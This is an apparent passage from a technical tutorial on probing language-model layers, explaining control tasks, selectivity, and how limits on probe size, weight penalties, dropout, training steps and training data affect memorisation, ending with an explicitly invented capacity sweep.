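The first two probes differ by only 10 parameters, but the MLP's control accuracy is 16.6 points higher. It also exceeds that of the full-rank linear probe, which has over four times as many parameters. The difference comes from the ReLU, which lets the MLP give the same tag to several separate regions of the layer's space.

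Hewitt and Liang's paper lists this MLP as having 10 hidden units in the results caption and one passage of the text, but 45 in another passage. With 45 units, the MLP would have 48,195 parameters, about as many as the full-rank linear probe, and its control accuracy would still be 9.4 points higher.

Voita and Titov set the probe's size during training rather than by hand. They measured description length, the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels. A larger probe takes more bits to describe, so it is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by at least as many bits. They started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and their training method removed units as it minimised the total description length.

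On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits to describe and the random ones 470, although an ordinary probe's accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. Voita and Titov found that the method kept a small probe for the real tags and a large one for the random tags. This is good evidence that the real task needs less capacity than memorising does. The description lengths also stayed stable across ten combinations of depth and hidden size, while accuracy did not.

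### Penalising large weights

Weight decay leaves the probe's architecture unchanged but makes large weights costly. Training minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the usual average loss over N training examples. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, which uses squared error instead of the log loss. Li and Subramani used it for their linear probes, because the best weights then have an exact formula:

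W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is a training vector, each row of Y has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and I is the identity matrix. The training vectors vary along a set of perpendicular directions. For each direction, let s² be the sum of the squared positions of all training vectors along it. Multiplying by XᵀX scales that direction by s², so without a penalty the formula divides by s², and with the penalty it divides by s² + λ. The penalty therefore multiplies the probe's weight along that direction by

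s² / (s² + λ)

With λ = 100, a strong direction with s² = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight, one with s² = 100 keeps half, and a weak one with s² = 1 keeps about 1%.

This should reduce accuracy more on random labels, because they make the probe separate words that the layer represents similarly. "Walked" and "jumped" are both past-tense verbs, so they may be close together along the strong directions and differ mainly along weak ones. The probe doesn't have to separate them on the real task, where they have the same tag, but they probably have different tags on the control task. If the two words are 0.1 apart along a weak direction, the probe needs a weight of 10 to make their scores differ by 1. For words that are 10 apart along a strong direction, a weight of 0.1 is enough, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times smaller.

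This argument assumes that the real property lies along strong directions, which is not always true. Sharma and colleagues probed small transformers for how deeply brackets were nested, and tried probes that used only the strongest few directions. This is like a ridge penalty that leaves some directions untouched and removes the rest. With the top ten directions, their probe explained only 8% of the variation in depth on ordinary test strings, and did worse than a lightly penalised probe that used all directions. The depth information evidently lay in weaker directions. A strong penalty can therefore prevent a probe from detecting a real property as well as from memorising labels.

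In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, weight decay worked best for dependency edges. Setting it to 0.1 lowered the one-hidden-layer MLP's control accuracy by 8.7 points and its real accuracy by 1.8, so selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2. For the bilinear probe, setting it to 0.01 raised control accuracy slightly but raised real accuracy more, from 89.0% to 91.0%. In that case, the penalty seems to have reduced ordinary overfitting without reducing memorisation of words. Hewitt and Liang found no setting that worked in every case, and note that it is unclear in advance which one to choose.

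The same λ can also shrink a probe's weights a lot in one experiment and hardly at all in another, because s² grows with the number of examples and with the square of the activations' size. Li and Subramani set λ to 0.01. If 10,000 training vectors have a typical value of 0.1 along some direction, then s² is 100 and the direction keeps 99.99% of its weight. Their largest activations were around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most about 40 in Llama-3-8B, and values 200 times as large make s² 40,000 times as large.

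*Where meaning lives* (2026) uses much stronger penalties, with λ between 1,000 and 10,000, in ridge probes trained on 4,000 words. If the vectors had a variance of 1 along a direction, s² would be about 4,000, and the probe would keep about 80% of its weight along that direction at λ = 1,000 and 29% at λ = 10,000. The study uses selectivity as its main measure, but its control permutes the labels across words. If each word occurs only once, this control cannot show whether the penalty reduced memorisation.

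Most researchers choose λ to maximise accuracy on the real task. For example, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell grammatical sentences from scrambled ones. They rescaled every entry of the vectors to a variance of 1, which makes penalties easier to compare across layers. They then tried values of λ from 0.25 to 32 and kept the one with the best validation score, without running a control task. This procedure finds the penalty that generalises best, but that penalty may not prevent memorisation.

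Wang and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight instead of its square. The penalty on a small weight then does not shrink as quickly as under weight decay, so training sets many weights to exactly zero. They increased this penalty until only about 0.01% of the weights remained, then trained a new probe with weight decay on the roughly 10 neurons with those weights. The new probes still worked well on sentences from a separate grammar benchmark. Such a probe has about 11 parameters, so it can memorise very little, even counting the information used to choose the neurons. Probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons also did better than chance, but not as well as those on the selected neurons.

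The real and control probes should use the same penalty, as they do in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. If a researcher tuned the control probe separately, its accuracy would measure how much a different probe from the one used on the real task could memorise.

### Why dropout can leave memorisation intact

Dropout sets each entry of the vector to zero with probability p at every training step, and usually scales up the remaining entries to compensate. At test time the probe receives the full vector. Hewitt and Liang applied dropout to the inputs of all their probes and to the hidden layers of the MLPs.

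Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. This gap shows how much of what the probe has learned applies only to the training examples. But memorising the tags of words that recur in the test set raises both scores, so it creates no gap. Hewitt writes in the post for Stanford NLP that regularising a probe to reduce the gap does not encourage selectivity.

Dropout may even help a probe memorise words. A layer usually spreads information about a word over many vector entries, so a probe that loses 40% of them can still identify the word from the other 600 or so. Training on incomplete vectors teaches the probe to recognise the word from many different sets of entries, which should help when a new context changes some of the entries. With dropout of 0.4, the control accuracy of the one-hidden-layer part-of-speech MLP rose from 92.8% to 93.4%, and that of the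 two-layer MLP from 93.2% to 94.1%.

Linear and bilinear probes behaved differently. Dropout reduced control accuracy by 3.9 points for the linear part-of-speech probe and by 8.7 for the bilinear dependency probe, whose real accuracy rose by 1.4. Hewitt and Liang do not explain this, but a short calculation suggests a reason. For a linear probe with squared error, we can average the loss on one example over all the random deletions:

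average loss = (y − w·h)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on squared weights, so for a linear probe dropout is a form of weight decay. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it penalises a weight more if the entry that weight multiplies is large. An MLP can avoid the penalty more easily, for example by having many hidden units respond to the same words, so that dropping some of them has little effect.

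In the table, the bilinear probe with dropout has a selectivity of 16.7, by far the highest of the dependency probes. Hewitt and Liang write that their hand-picked settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases, but the hand-picked setting for this probe reached only 7.9. Their text also gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the bilinear probe without dropout, but the table lists 6.6 for that probe. Dropout is therefore still worth trying on linear and bilinear probes, as long as the researcher measures its effect on the control task.

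### Pruning the network to make a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, removed the MLP and used parts of the network itself as the probe. They kept BERT's trained weights fixed and searched for a subset that performs the task when the others are set to zero. Each weight, or group of weights, has a mask that is either 1 or 0. Because training by small steps cannot adjust a plain on-off switch, they used random masks that could also take values in between, and minimised

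loss = task loss + λ × (expected share of masks that are not zero)

By their count, BERT's layers contain 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768. A probe with one mask per matrix takes only 72 bits to describe, and a probe with one mask per neuron takes 55,296. Their MLP with a full-size hidden layer has about 1.2 million parameters and needs at least one bit for each.

The masks can only remove what BERT has learned, so it should be hard to store arbitrary labels in them. Cao and colleagues tested this by randomising the network instead of the labels, resetting either the layers above BERT's word vectors or the whole network. The scores below are accuracy for parts of speech, the share of words with the correct head and relation for dependency parsing, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for finding names.

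| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Pruning | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Pruning | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Finding names | Pruning | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Finding names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

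Pruning scored higher than the MLP on the trained network in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also describe pruning as less able to learn a task on its own, but the table supports this only in part. On the fully reset network, pruning scored 22 points below the MLP at finding names and 3 points below it at dependency parsing. At tagging parts of speech, however, it scored higher than the MLP on both reset networks.

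A control task on trained BERT is needed to show how much a pruning probe can memorise there, because low scores on a reset network would not show this. Like prompting, a pruning probe uses the network's own layers to produce its answer, and prompting did badly on a random copy of GPT-2 but had the highest control accuracy on the trained one.

Cao and colleagues varied the complexity of each probe and found that pruning was more accurate than the MLP at every level. Pruning still did well on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing with 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. But these counts leave out the classifier that turns BERT's output into labels, which both kinds of probe train from scratch. For part-of-speech tagging, this classifier is a linear layer, which can memorise a good deal by itself. The 72 bits are only what pruning adds to a linear probe,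 so they understate the pruning probe's total capacity.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this method, training masks with the same kind of penalty and then rounding each one to 0 or 1.

### Small probes on newer language models

Li and Subramani also compared their linear probes with MLPs that had only 64 hidden units and a weight decay of 0.01. At most depths, the MLPs predicted lexemes slightly more accurately than the linear probes but were less selective. Li and Subramani attribute some of the extra accuracy to memorisation. The linear probes were also more selective on average for inflection, though the results varied more. Turkish was an exception, as the MLPs were more selective in several model families.

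These results agree with Hewitt and Liang's finding that linear probes tend to be more selective, but they do not isolate the effect of probe size. The linear probes were trained with squared error and one kind of penalty, while the MLPs were trained with log loss, a different penalty and early stopping. The MLPs also may not have been larger. With 4,096 inputs and 5,000 lexemes, for example, a linear probe has about 20 million weights, while an MLP with 64 hidden units has fewer than 600,000.

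For yes-or-no properties, an MLP probe nearly always has many more parameters than a linear probe. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) trains probes to predict when an AI agent should manage its memory, for instance by compressing it. Each probe takes 4,096 inputs. The linear probes have 4,097 parameters each, while the MLPs, which have 256 hidden units, have 1,049,089. The study uses an MLP as its main reference because it had the highest F1, but the higher score does not show whether the MLP used its additional million parameters to decode something the linear probe could not use or to memorise part of the training data. A control task with recurring units could help distinguish these possibilities.

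None of these newer studies compares how rank limits, hidden sizes, weight decay and dropout affect control accuracy, so it is uncertain how far Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo apply to larger models. The best setting probably also differs between layers, because layers differ in the size of their activations and in how easily words can be identified from them.

A smaller probe also cannot help if both scores are high because guessing is easy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes on language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's top ten. In a task about the colours of objects, probes scored above 0.82, but Nadaf rejected six such results because of the control task and attributed the scores to label frequencies. There are few common colours, so a probe can often include the right one in its top ten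 without using the layer. Even the smallest probe can learn that, so the remedy is a stricter measure, such as counting only the top answer.

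## Limiting training steps and training data

Training a probe for fewer steps or on fewer examples can also make it memorise less. Neither change affects the architecture, so a researcher can reduce the capacity of an MLP with 1,000 hidden units without making it smaller. Both methods assume that a probe learns a regular pattern sooner, and from fewer examples, than it memorises thousands of separate word labels. The evidence for this assumption is much better for training data than for training steps.

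### Step limits and validation-based stopping

"Early stopping" can mean either a step limit, which ends training after a fixed number of updates to the probe's weights, or validation-based stopping, which ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops improving.

By default, Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate whenever a pass through the data ended without a new lowest validation loss, and stopped training after four such passes in a row. In a separate experiment, they reduced the maximum number of steps from 100,000 to 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000 or 1,500.

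Validation-based stopping keeps a probe from overfitting to individual training examples, but not from memorising a label for each word. The validation sentences contain mostly the same words as the training sentences, and in a type-level control those words have the same random labels, so memorising them lowers the validation loss too and training continues. The same happens on the real task if the probe is memorising each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang's MLP reached 92.8% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels with this stopping rule.

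Early stopping has a better record with mislabelled data, where the wrong labels belong to individual examples. Memorising those labels lowers accuracy on correctly labelled test data, so stopping before memorisation sets in helps. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tests a rule that stops training an MLP when a measure of statistical complexity peaks. The rule lowered test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but by 31 points when 60% were. In a type-level control, memorising raises the held-out score, so a rule that monitors this score would not stop training when memorisation begins.

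Some software that stops training early also chooses which checkpoint to keep, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes how the machine-learning library scikit-learn does this. If the user turns on early stopping, the library sets aside 10% of the training data and, when training ends, restores the weights that had the best accuracy on that 10%. These weights can come from long before training stopped. The number of steps to report is the number the probe had taken at the chosen checkpoint, because that is what matters for memorisation.

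### How a step limit resembles a weight penalty

For a linear probe with squared error, we can calculate what a step limit does. Suppose the weights start at zero and every step uses all the training examples. Along a direction of strength s (as defined for ridge regression in the previous section), each step of size η closes a fraction ηs² of the remaining distance to the final weight. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηs²)ᵗ of the distance remains, so the share learned is

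1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

A ridge penalty leaves a share of s² / (s² + λ). For weak directions, the two shares are nearly equal if λ = 1/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps has nearly the same effect as halving the penalty. The table compares the two shares for η = 0.1.

| Steps | Matching λ | Direction with s² = 1: step limit / ridge | Direction with s² = 0.001: step limit / ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 99.5% / 83.3% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
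| 50,000 | 0.0002 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.3% / 83.3% |

After 50 steps, the probe has learned nearly everything along the strong direction and almost nothing along the weak one, but by 50,000 steps it has learned both. Larger steps don't solve the slow learning along the weak direction, because training becomes unstable once ηs² exceeds 2 for the strongest direction.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) examines how closely early stopping resembles ridge regression when the training steps are infinitely small. With λ matched to the training time as above, the expected squared distance between the learned and true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, however long training lasts. If we average over possible true weights and use the best setting for each method, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. The methods are not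 equivalent, since no choice of λ makes the shares equal for all directions at once. But the paper also shows that early stopping gives exactly the same weights as a different penalty, which is heavier on weak directions and loosens as training goes on.

### Whether random labels depend on weak directions

A step limit reduces memorisation only if the probe needs the layer's weak directions to fit the random labels and its strong ones to predict the property. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained linear probes on 5,000 images from ten classes, gave some of the images wrong labels, and varied how many of the layer's strongest directions the probe could use.

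The 40 strongest directions contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the classes' average vectors. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, a probe on all 1,280 directions of one network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 49.0% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. A probe on only about 60 directions reached 85.0%, close to the 88.8% of a probe trained on correct labels. So the full probe had used the weaker directions mainly to fit wrong labels.

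Part of this gain came from having fewer directions, since randomly chosen directions gave roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement, depending on the network. Wang and Zhang did not test early stopping, and their wrong labels belonged to single images, not to recurring units such as words.

Random labels for words may also depend on strong directions. A direction gets stronger as more training vectors vary along it, so common words tend to have strong directions. In the extreme case, each of the layer's vectors contains a single 1 that marks the word, and s² for each word equals the number of times it occurs. If "the" occurs 47,500 times and the step size is 1/47,500, the probe learns the label of "the" completely in one step. After 1,500 steps, it has learned about 96% of the weight for a word that occurs 100 times and 27% for one that occurs 10 times.

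Even 27% is enough for a correct prediction, because the probe chooses the label with the highest score and every other label scores zero for that word. In this layer, the probe would get every training word right after a single step. In real layers the vectors of different words overlap, so the probe has to separate them before it can predict their labels, which takes more steps. But a step limit can make a probe's weights much smaller without lowering its control accuracy much.

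The assumption can also fail for the real property. The small transformers that tracked nested brackets encoded nesting depth mostly in weak directions, so a strict limit on training steps could have kept a probe from finding it.

### Hewitt and Liang's results with step limits

Reducing the maximum number of training steps from 100,000 to 1,500 had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech, but it made the MLP probes for dependency edges more selective. Hewitt and Liang tried six methods and list dropout and early stopping as the two that did not work. None of their hand-picked probes used a step limit.

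The step limits may have been too loose to show an effect. Hewitt and Liang write that 100,000 steps are about 40 passes through their 39,832 training sentences, which implies 2,500 steps per pass and about 16 sentences per step. The strictest limit of 1,500 steps then covers 0.6 of a pass, or about 24,000 sentences, which is six times as many as in their 10% training set. At the corpus average of 24 words per sentence, the probe still saw about 570,000 labelled word tokens, which is plenty for memorising the labels of common words.

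The loosest limits may have had no effect. If the validation loss was lowest after the fifth pass, for example, the default rule would have ended training after the ninth pass, at 22,500 steps. Limits of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps would then have produced the same probe.

These are inferences from the published figures, and only experiments with lower limits could confirm them. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), the accuracy of linear probes that predict speech sounds from the layers of speech models leveled off after only 300 updates. If a part-of-speech probe learns about as quickly, limits between 50 and 500 steps would be more informative than those Hewitt and Liang tried.

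Hewitt and Liang's optimiser, Adam, may also have weakened the effect. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients change faster than in the calculation above, and the probe may learn weak directions sooner. A step limit may therefore restrict the probe less with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

### Giving the real and control probes the same budget

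Under validation-based stopping, the real and control probes can train for very different lengths of time. If the real probe stops after 5 passes over the training data and the control probe keeps memorising for 30, the control probe has trained six times as long, so its accuracy overstates how much the real probe could have memorised before it stopped.

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues trained an MLP probe to predict 17 parts of speech from RoBERTa's vectors, using validation performance to decide when to stop. They then trained a new probe on random word labels for the same number of updates. Real accuracy averaged 96% and control accuracy 63%, for a selectivity of 33 points.

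This selectivity can't be compared directly with the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's MLP, partly because the stopping rules differ. Hewitt and Liang gave the real and control probes the same stopping rule but not the same number of steps. Starace and colleagues' control probe might have scored well above 63% if it had trained until its own validation loss stopped improving. Their result measures how much a probe could memorise in the number of steps the real probe needed, while Hewitt and Liang's measures how much the whole training procedure could memorise. Starace and colleagues' comparison is therefore better for interpreting one particular real accuracy.

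A fair comparison also requires matching the learning rate. If the rate falls whenever the validation loss fails to improve, as in Hewitt and Liang's setup, two probes can take the same number of steps but with very different step sizes. The simplest solution is to set one learning rate schedule and one step limit in advance and use them for both tasks.

### Training on 10% or 1% of the data

Shrinking the training set should lower control accuracy more than real accuracy, because a probe can use a layer's representation to infer the part of speech of a word it has never seen, but not the word's random label. Hewitt and Liang tested this by training probes on 4,000 and 400 sentences, about 10% and 1% of their data. Selectivity rose with little loss of real accuracy for parts of speech, but real accuracy fell substantially for dependency edges.

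They took these percentages from Zhang and Bowman, who had used them to compare trained and untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman probed for 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table shows accuracy for the best layer of the language model trained on 63 million sentences, the first layer of an untrained network, and a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag.

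| Task | Source of the prediction | 100% of data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Language model | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech | Untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Part of speech | Lookup table | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | Language model | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertags | Untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Supertags | Lookup table | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

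For parts of speech, cutting the training data to 1% of the sentences widens the language model's lead over the untrained network from 3.2 points to 20.3. The probe on the language model loses only 2.1 points, so it cannot have depended much on memorising the other 99%.

However, the lookup table still gets 81.8% right with 1% of the data, only 8.1 points less than with all of it. That 1% is about 400 sentences, which contain most of the common words, and those words make up most of the test set. A probe trained on 1% of the data can therefore still get much of its accuracy by memorising words.

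Real accuracy falls much more for supertags, by 9.2 points for the language model. With 1% of the data, each supertag has only about 7 training tokens on average, and many rare supertags never occur. The probe therefore lacks examples of the real categories as well as of the words.

The amount of training data can change which network looks better. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input sentence. A probe trained on all the data reached 92.1% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from the first layer of one autoencoder, below the 93.7% it reached from the untrained network. With 1% of the data, the probe reached 81.1% from the autoencoder, above the 74.5% from the untrained network.

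If the researcher keeps the number of passes through the data fixed, reducing the data also reduces the number of training steps. At 16 sentences per step, one pass through 400 sentences takes 25 steps, so 40 passes take 1,000 steps. If the researcher instead fixes the number of steps at 100,000, the probe sees each sentence 4,000 times and can fit its few examples very closely. A report should therefore state whether the number of passes or the number of steps was held constant.

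Selectivity is hard to interpret when the training and test sets have little in common. Wang and colleagues probed for statistics of short word sequences and split the data so that no sequence occurred in both sets. They scored these probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. All the control scores were negative, so selectivity was higher than the real score. Shrinking a training set moves an experiment closer to this case, in which control scores are low because the two sets don't overlap.

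Scores from small training sets also depend on which examples the researcher draws. Wang and colleagues average over three random subsamples when they reduce the training data. Selectivity is especially uncertain because it is the difference between two uncertain scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, give a limit on how far a trained probe's accuracy is likely to be from the best that its type could achieve. The limit for selectivity is twice as large. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so selectivity needs four times as much data to reach the same limit as accuracy.

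However, their numerical example greatly underestimates how many examples are needed. They conclude that 40,000 are enough for a limit of 0.05 with a linear probe on 4,096 inputs, but they count the possible probes by multiplying the 2³² possible values of a weight by the 4,097 weights. The correct count is 2³² to the power of 4,097, which raises the formula's result to about 73 million examples. In their experiments, the recommended sample sizes were large enough to detect differences between probes reliably, so the method is more useful as a tested rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

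### Description length as a summary of all training-set sizes

Voita and Titov avoid having to choose one training-set size. Besides the method that prunes the probe during training, they measured description length with an online code, which needs only ordinary probes. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

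1. The sender transmits the first block with a code that gives every label the same length. With K labels, this costs log₂ K bits per label.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, starting from the same random weights, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
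4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. With 45 tags, a label costs 5.49 bits without a probe, and 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time, up to 50% and then 100%. A probe that predicts well after a few blocks keeps the total short. One that needs most of the data to reach the same accuracy produces a longer code.

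They applied this to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the random tags. Accuracies are for the test set.

| Layer | Accuracy | Online description length, in kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First context-sensitive layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
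| Second context-sensitive layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the first context-sensitive layer, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The probe reached high accuracy on both tasks but needed far more examples for the random tags. This is strong evidence that ELMo makes parts of speech easier to learn than an arbitrary labelling of the same words.

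The difference is clearest for the word vectors, where control accuracy is higher than real accuracy because these vectors identify words but not their use in the sentence. The real tags still have the shorter description. The accuracies correctly measure what a probe can do with all the data, though Voita and Titov call them misleading in this case. Description length also reflects how quickly the probe learns as it gets more data.

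Both the random tags and the real tags take more bits on ELMo's second context-sensitive layer than on its first. The random tags should take more bits if words are harder to identify on the second layer. Because the real tags do too, the second layer's higher selectivity does not mean that it makes parts of speech easier to learn. The accuracy ranking of the two layers changed with the random seed. The first layer was ahead by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second was ahead by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The description lengths ranked the layers the same way for all five seeds.

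The size of the probe still affects the online length for the random tags. Across ten combinations of depth and hidden size, the online length on the first context-sensitive layer stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits for the real tags but ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits for the random ones. The ratio of random to real length therefore depends on the probe, although it was above five in every case.

A probe may also use word identity even when the description is short. The real tags compress about 30-fold from ELMo's word vectors alone, which contain no context. ELMo builds these vectors from a word's letters, so words with the same ending may have similar vectors, and the probe can learn a pattern that covers many words. Description length separates labels that follow a pattern from labels that don't, but it does not identify the pattern.

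*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the online code, updating its probe after every 10 examples. It averages the code length over 10 random orderings of the data because the length depends on which examples come first.

### Losing the real property with too little data

If the training set becomes too small, real and control accuracy both fall from high to low. A researcher could then conclude that the original real accuracy came from memorising, when the probe had too few examples to learn the property.

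The amount of training data a probe needs varies widely between properties. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the first two kinds of probe and by up to 0.21 for the instruction-following probes. The median number of conversations needed for half of the possible improvement was 22 for the first two properties and 164 for instruction-following.

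The difference came mainly from the variety of ways a reply can fail to follow an instruction, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document that the user supplied. The instruction probes needed only about 11 conversations of each kind, not many more than the 7 needed for the other properties, but learning to detect one kind of failure helped much less with the others. A random 1% of a dataset may leave out some kinds.

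A low score in such a case can be very weak evidence about what information the layer contains. When the language models that wrote the conversations received only a general description of instruction-following, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.71 even with 590 conversations. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when Checkervarty trained it on conversations from the evaluation datasets themselves, so the layer did contain the information and the lower score was due to the training data.

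Running a positive control at each training-set size can reveal this mistake. If a probe trained on 400 sentences cannot decode a property the layer is known to carry, its low score on the property of interest is not evidence of earlier memorisation, and the training set has to be larger.

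## Running a capacity sweep and deciding what the high/high result meant

In a capacity sweep, the researcher trains real and control probes at a series of capacities and compares the two accuracy curves. Testing only one smaller size would add just one more pair of accuracies, and nobody knows in advance which size will be informative.

### The procedure

1. Build the control task and calculate the floor and ceiling of both tasks.
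2. Choose one setting to vary, such as the number of hidden units, and keep the others fixed.
3. Choose a grid of values that runs from the original probe down to one that is too weak for the real task.
4. At each value, train real and control probes with identical settings. Repeat this with several draws of the control labels and several random seeds.
5. Plot both accuracies against the setting, with their spread.
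6. Pick a value using validation data and a rule chosen in advance, then report both accuracies at that value on test data.

Before running the sweep, the researcher can quickly check the control with a lookup table that records each word's control label in the training set and uses it to predict the labels in the test set. The table's score is the control's ceiling. If the ceiling is no higher than the floor, as happens when labels are shuffled per example or when the training and test sets share no word types, no probe can reveal memorisation on this control, and the sweep is not worth running.

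The values in the grid should differ by a roughly constant factor, because a probe with 990 hidden units behaves much like one with 1,000. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang tried 2, 4, 10 and 45 hidden units besides the default of 1,000, which leaves a wide gap between 45 and 1,000. The grid has to continue to smaller values until real accuracy clearly drops. Otherwise the researcher doesn't know whether an even smaller probe would have been enough, or whether the setting limits the probe at all.

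Label draws and seeds introduce different kinds of random variation. A new draw may give "the" a common tag instead of a rare one, while a new seed changes the probe's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Jiang used ten permutations of the labels across three seeds. A sweep with seven capacity values, five draws and three seeds needs 105 control probes and 21 real ones.

Varying one setting at a time makes the curves easy to read, but it can't put linear and MLP probes on the same axis. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues varied several settings at once. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 probes with up to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 hidden units and varying dropout. They then plotted each probe's real accuracy against its ability to fit shuffled labels on the training set. The best probes form a frontier, meaning that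 no other probe is both more accurate and worse at fitting shuffled labels than any of them. A researcher using a type-level control can make a similar plot with control accuracy on the horizontal axis.

On this plot, simple probes labelled parts of speech as accurately as complex ones, but accuracy on full dependency parsing rose with the probe's capacity to memorise.

If there is too little data for separate validation and test sets, nested cross-validation can still test the chosen setting on data that wasn't used to choose it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses it to choose a weight penalty. The researchers divided each task's questions into five folds and set one aside. They tried eight penalties, from 0.0001 to 1,000, on the other four folds, training on three and scoring the fourth until each had been the validation fold. They then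 retrained on all four with the best penalty and scored the fold they had set aside. They repeated this process with each of the other folds set aside in turn.

The scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.011 across folds, but for the weakest probe it was 0.053, so that probe's score of 0.524 was not clearly better than the chance level of 0.5.

### An invented sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher probes one layer for a word's part of speech and its language of origin, such as Latin or Old Norse. Both properties have ten labels with the same frequency distribution, so one type-level control works for both. The most frequent label covers 20% of tokens, which sets the floor at 20%. Since 95% of test tokens belong to word types that occur in training, the control's ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 96%. The table gives validation accuracies, with standard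 deviations across runs.

| Hidden units | Part of speech | Word origin | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 93.0 ± 0.5 |
| 300 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 92.8 ± 0.5 |
| 100 | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 87.9 ± 0.6 |
| 30 | 97.0 ± 0.1 | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 0.8 |
| 10 | 96.6 ± 0.2 | 66.0 ± 0.6 | 61.5 ± 1.1 |
| 3 | 78.4 ± 1.5 | 41.2 ± 1.2 | 37.0 ± 1.4 |
| 1 | 38.9 ± 2.0 | 26.5 ± 1.3 | 24.1 ± 1.2 |

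**Neither accuracy falls** between 1,000 and 300 hidden units by more than the spread, and neither rises by more than that. The smaller probe can still do everything the larger one did, so a researcher who stopped here would have learned nothing about either property. Hewitt and Liang's step limits for part-of-speech probes may have failed because they were too loose in the same way. The remedy is to try smaller values or vary a different setting.

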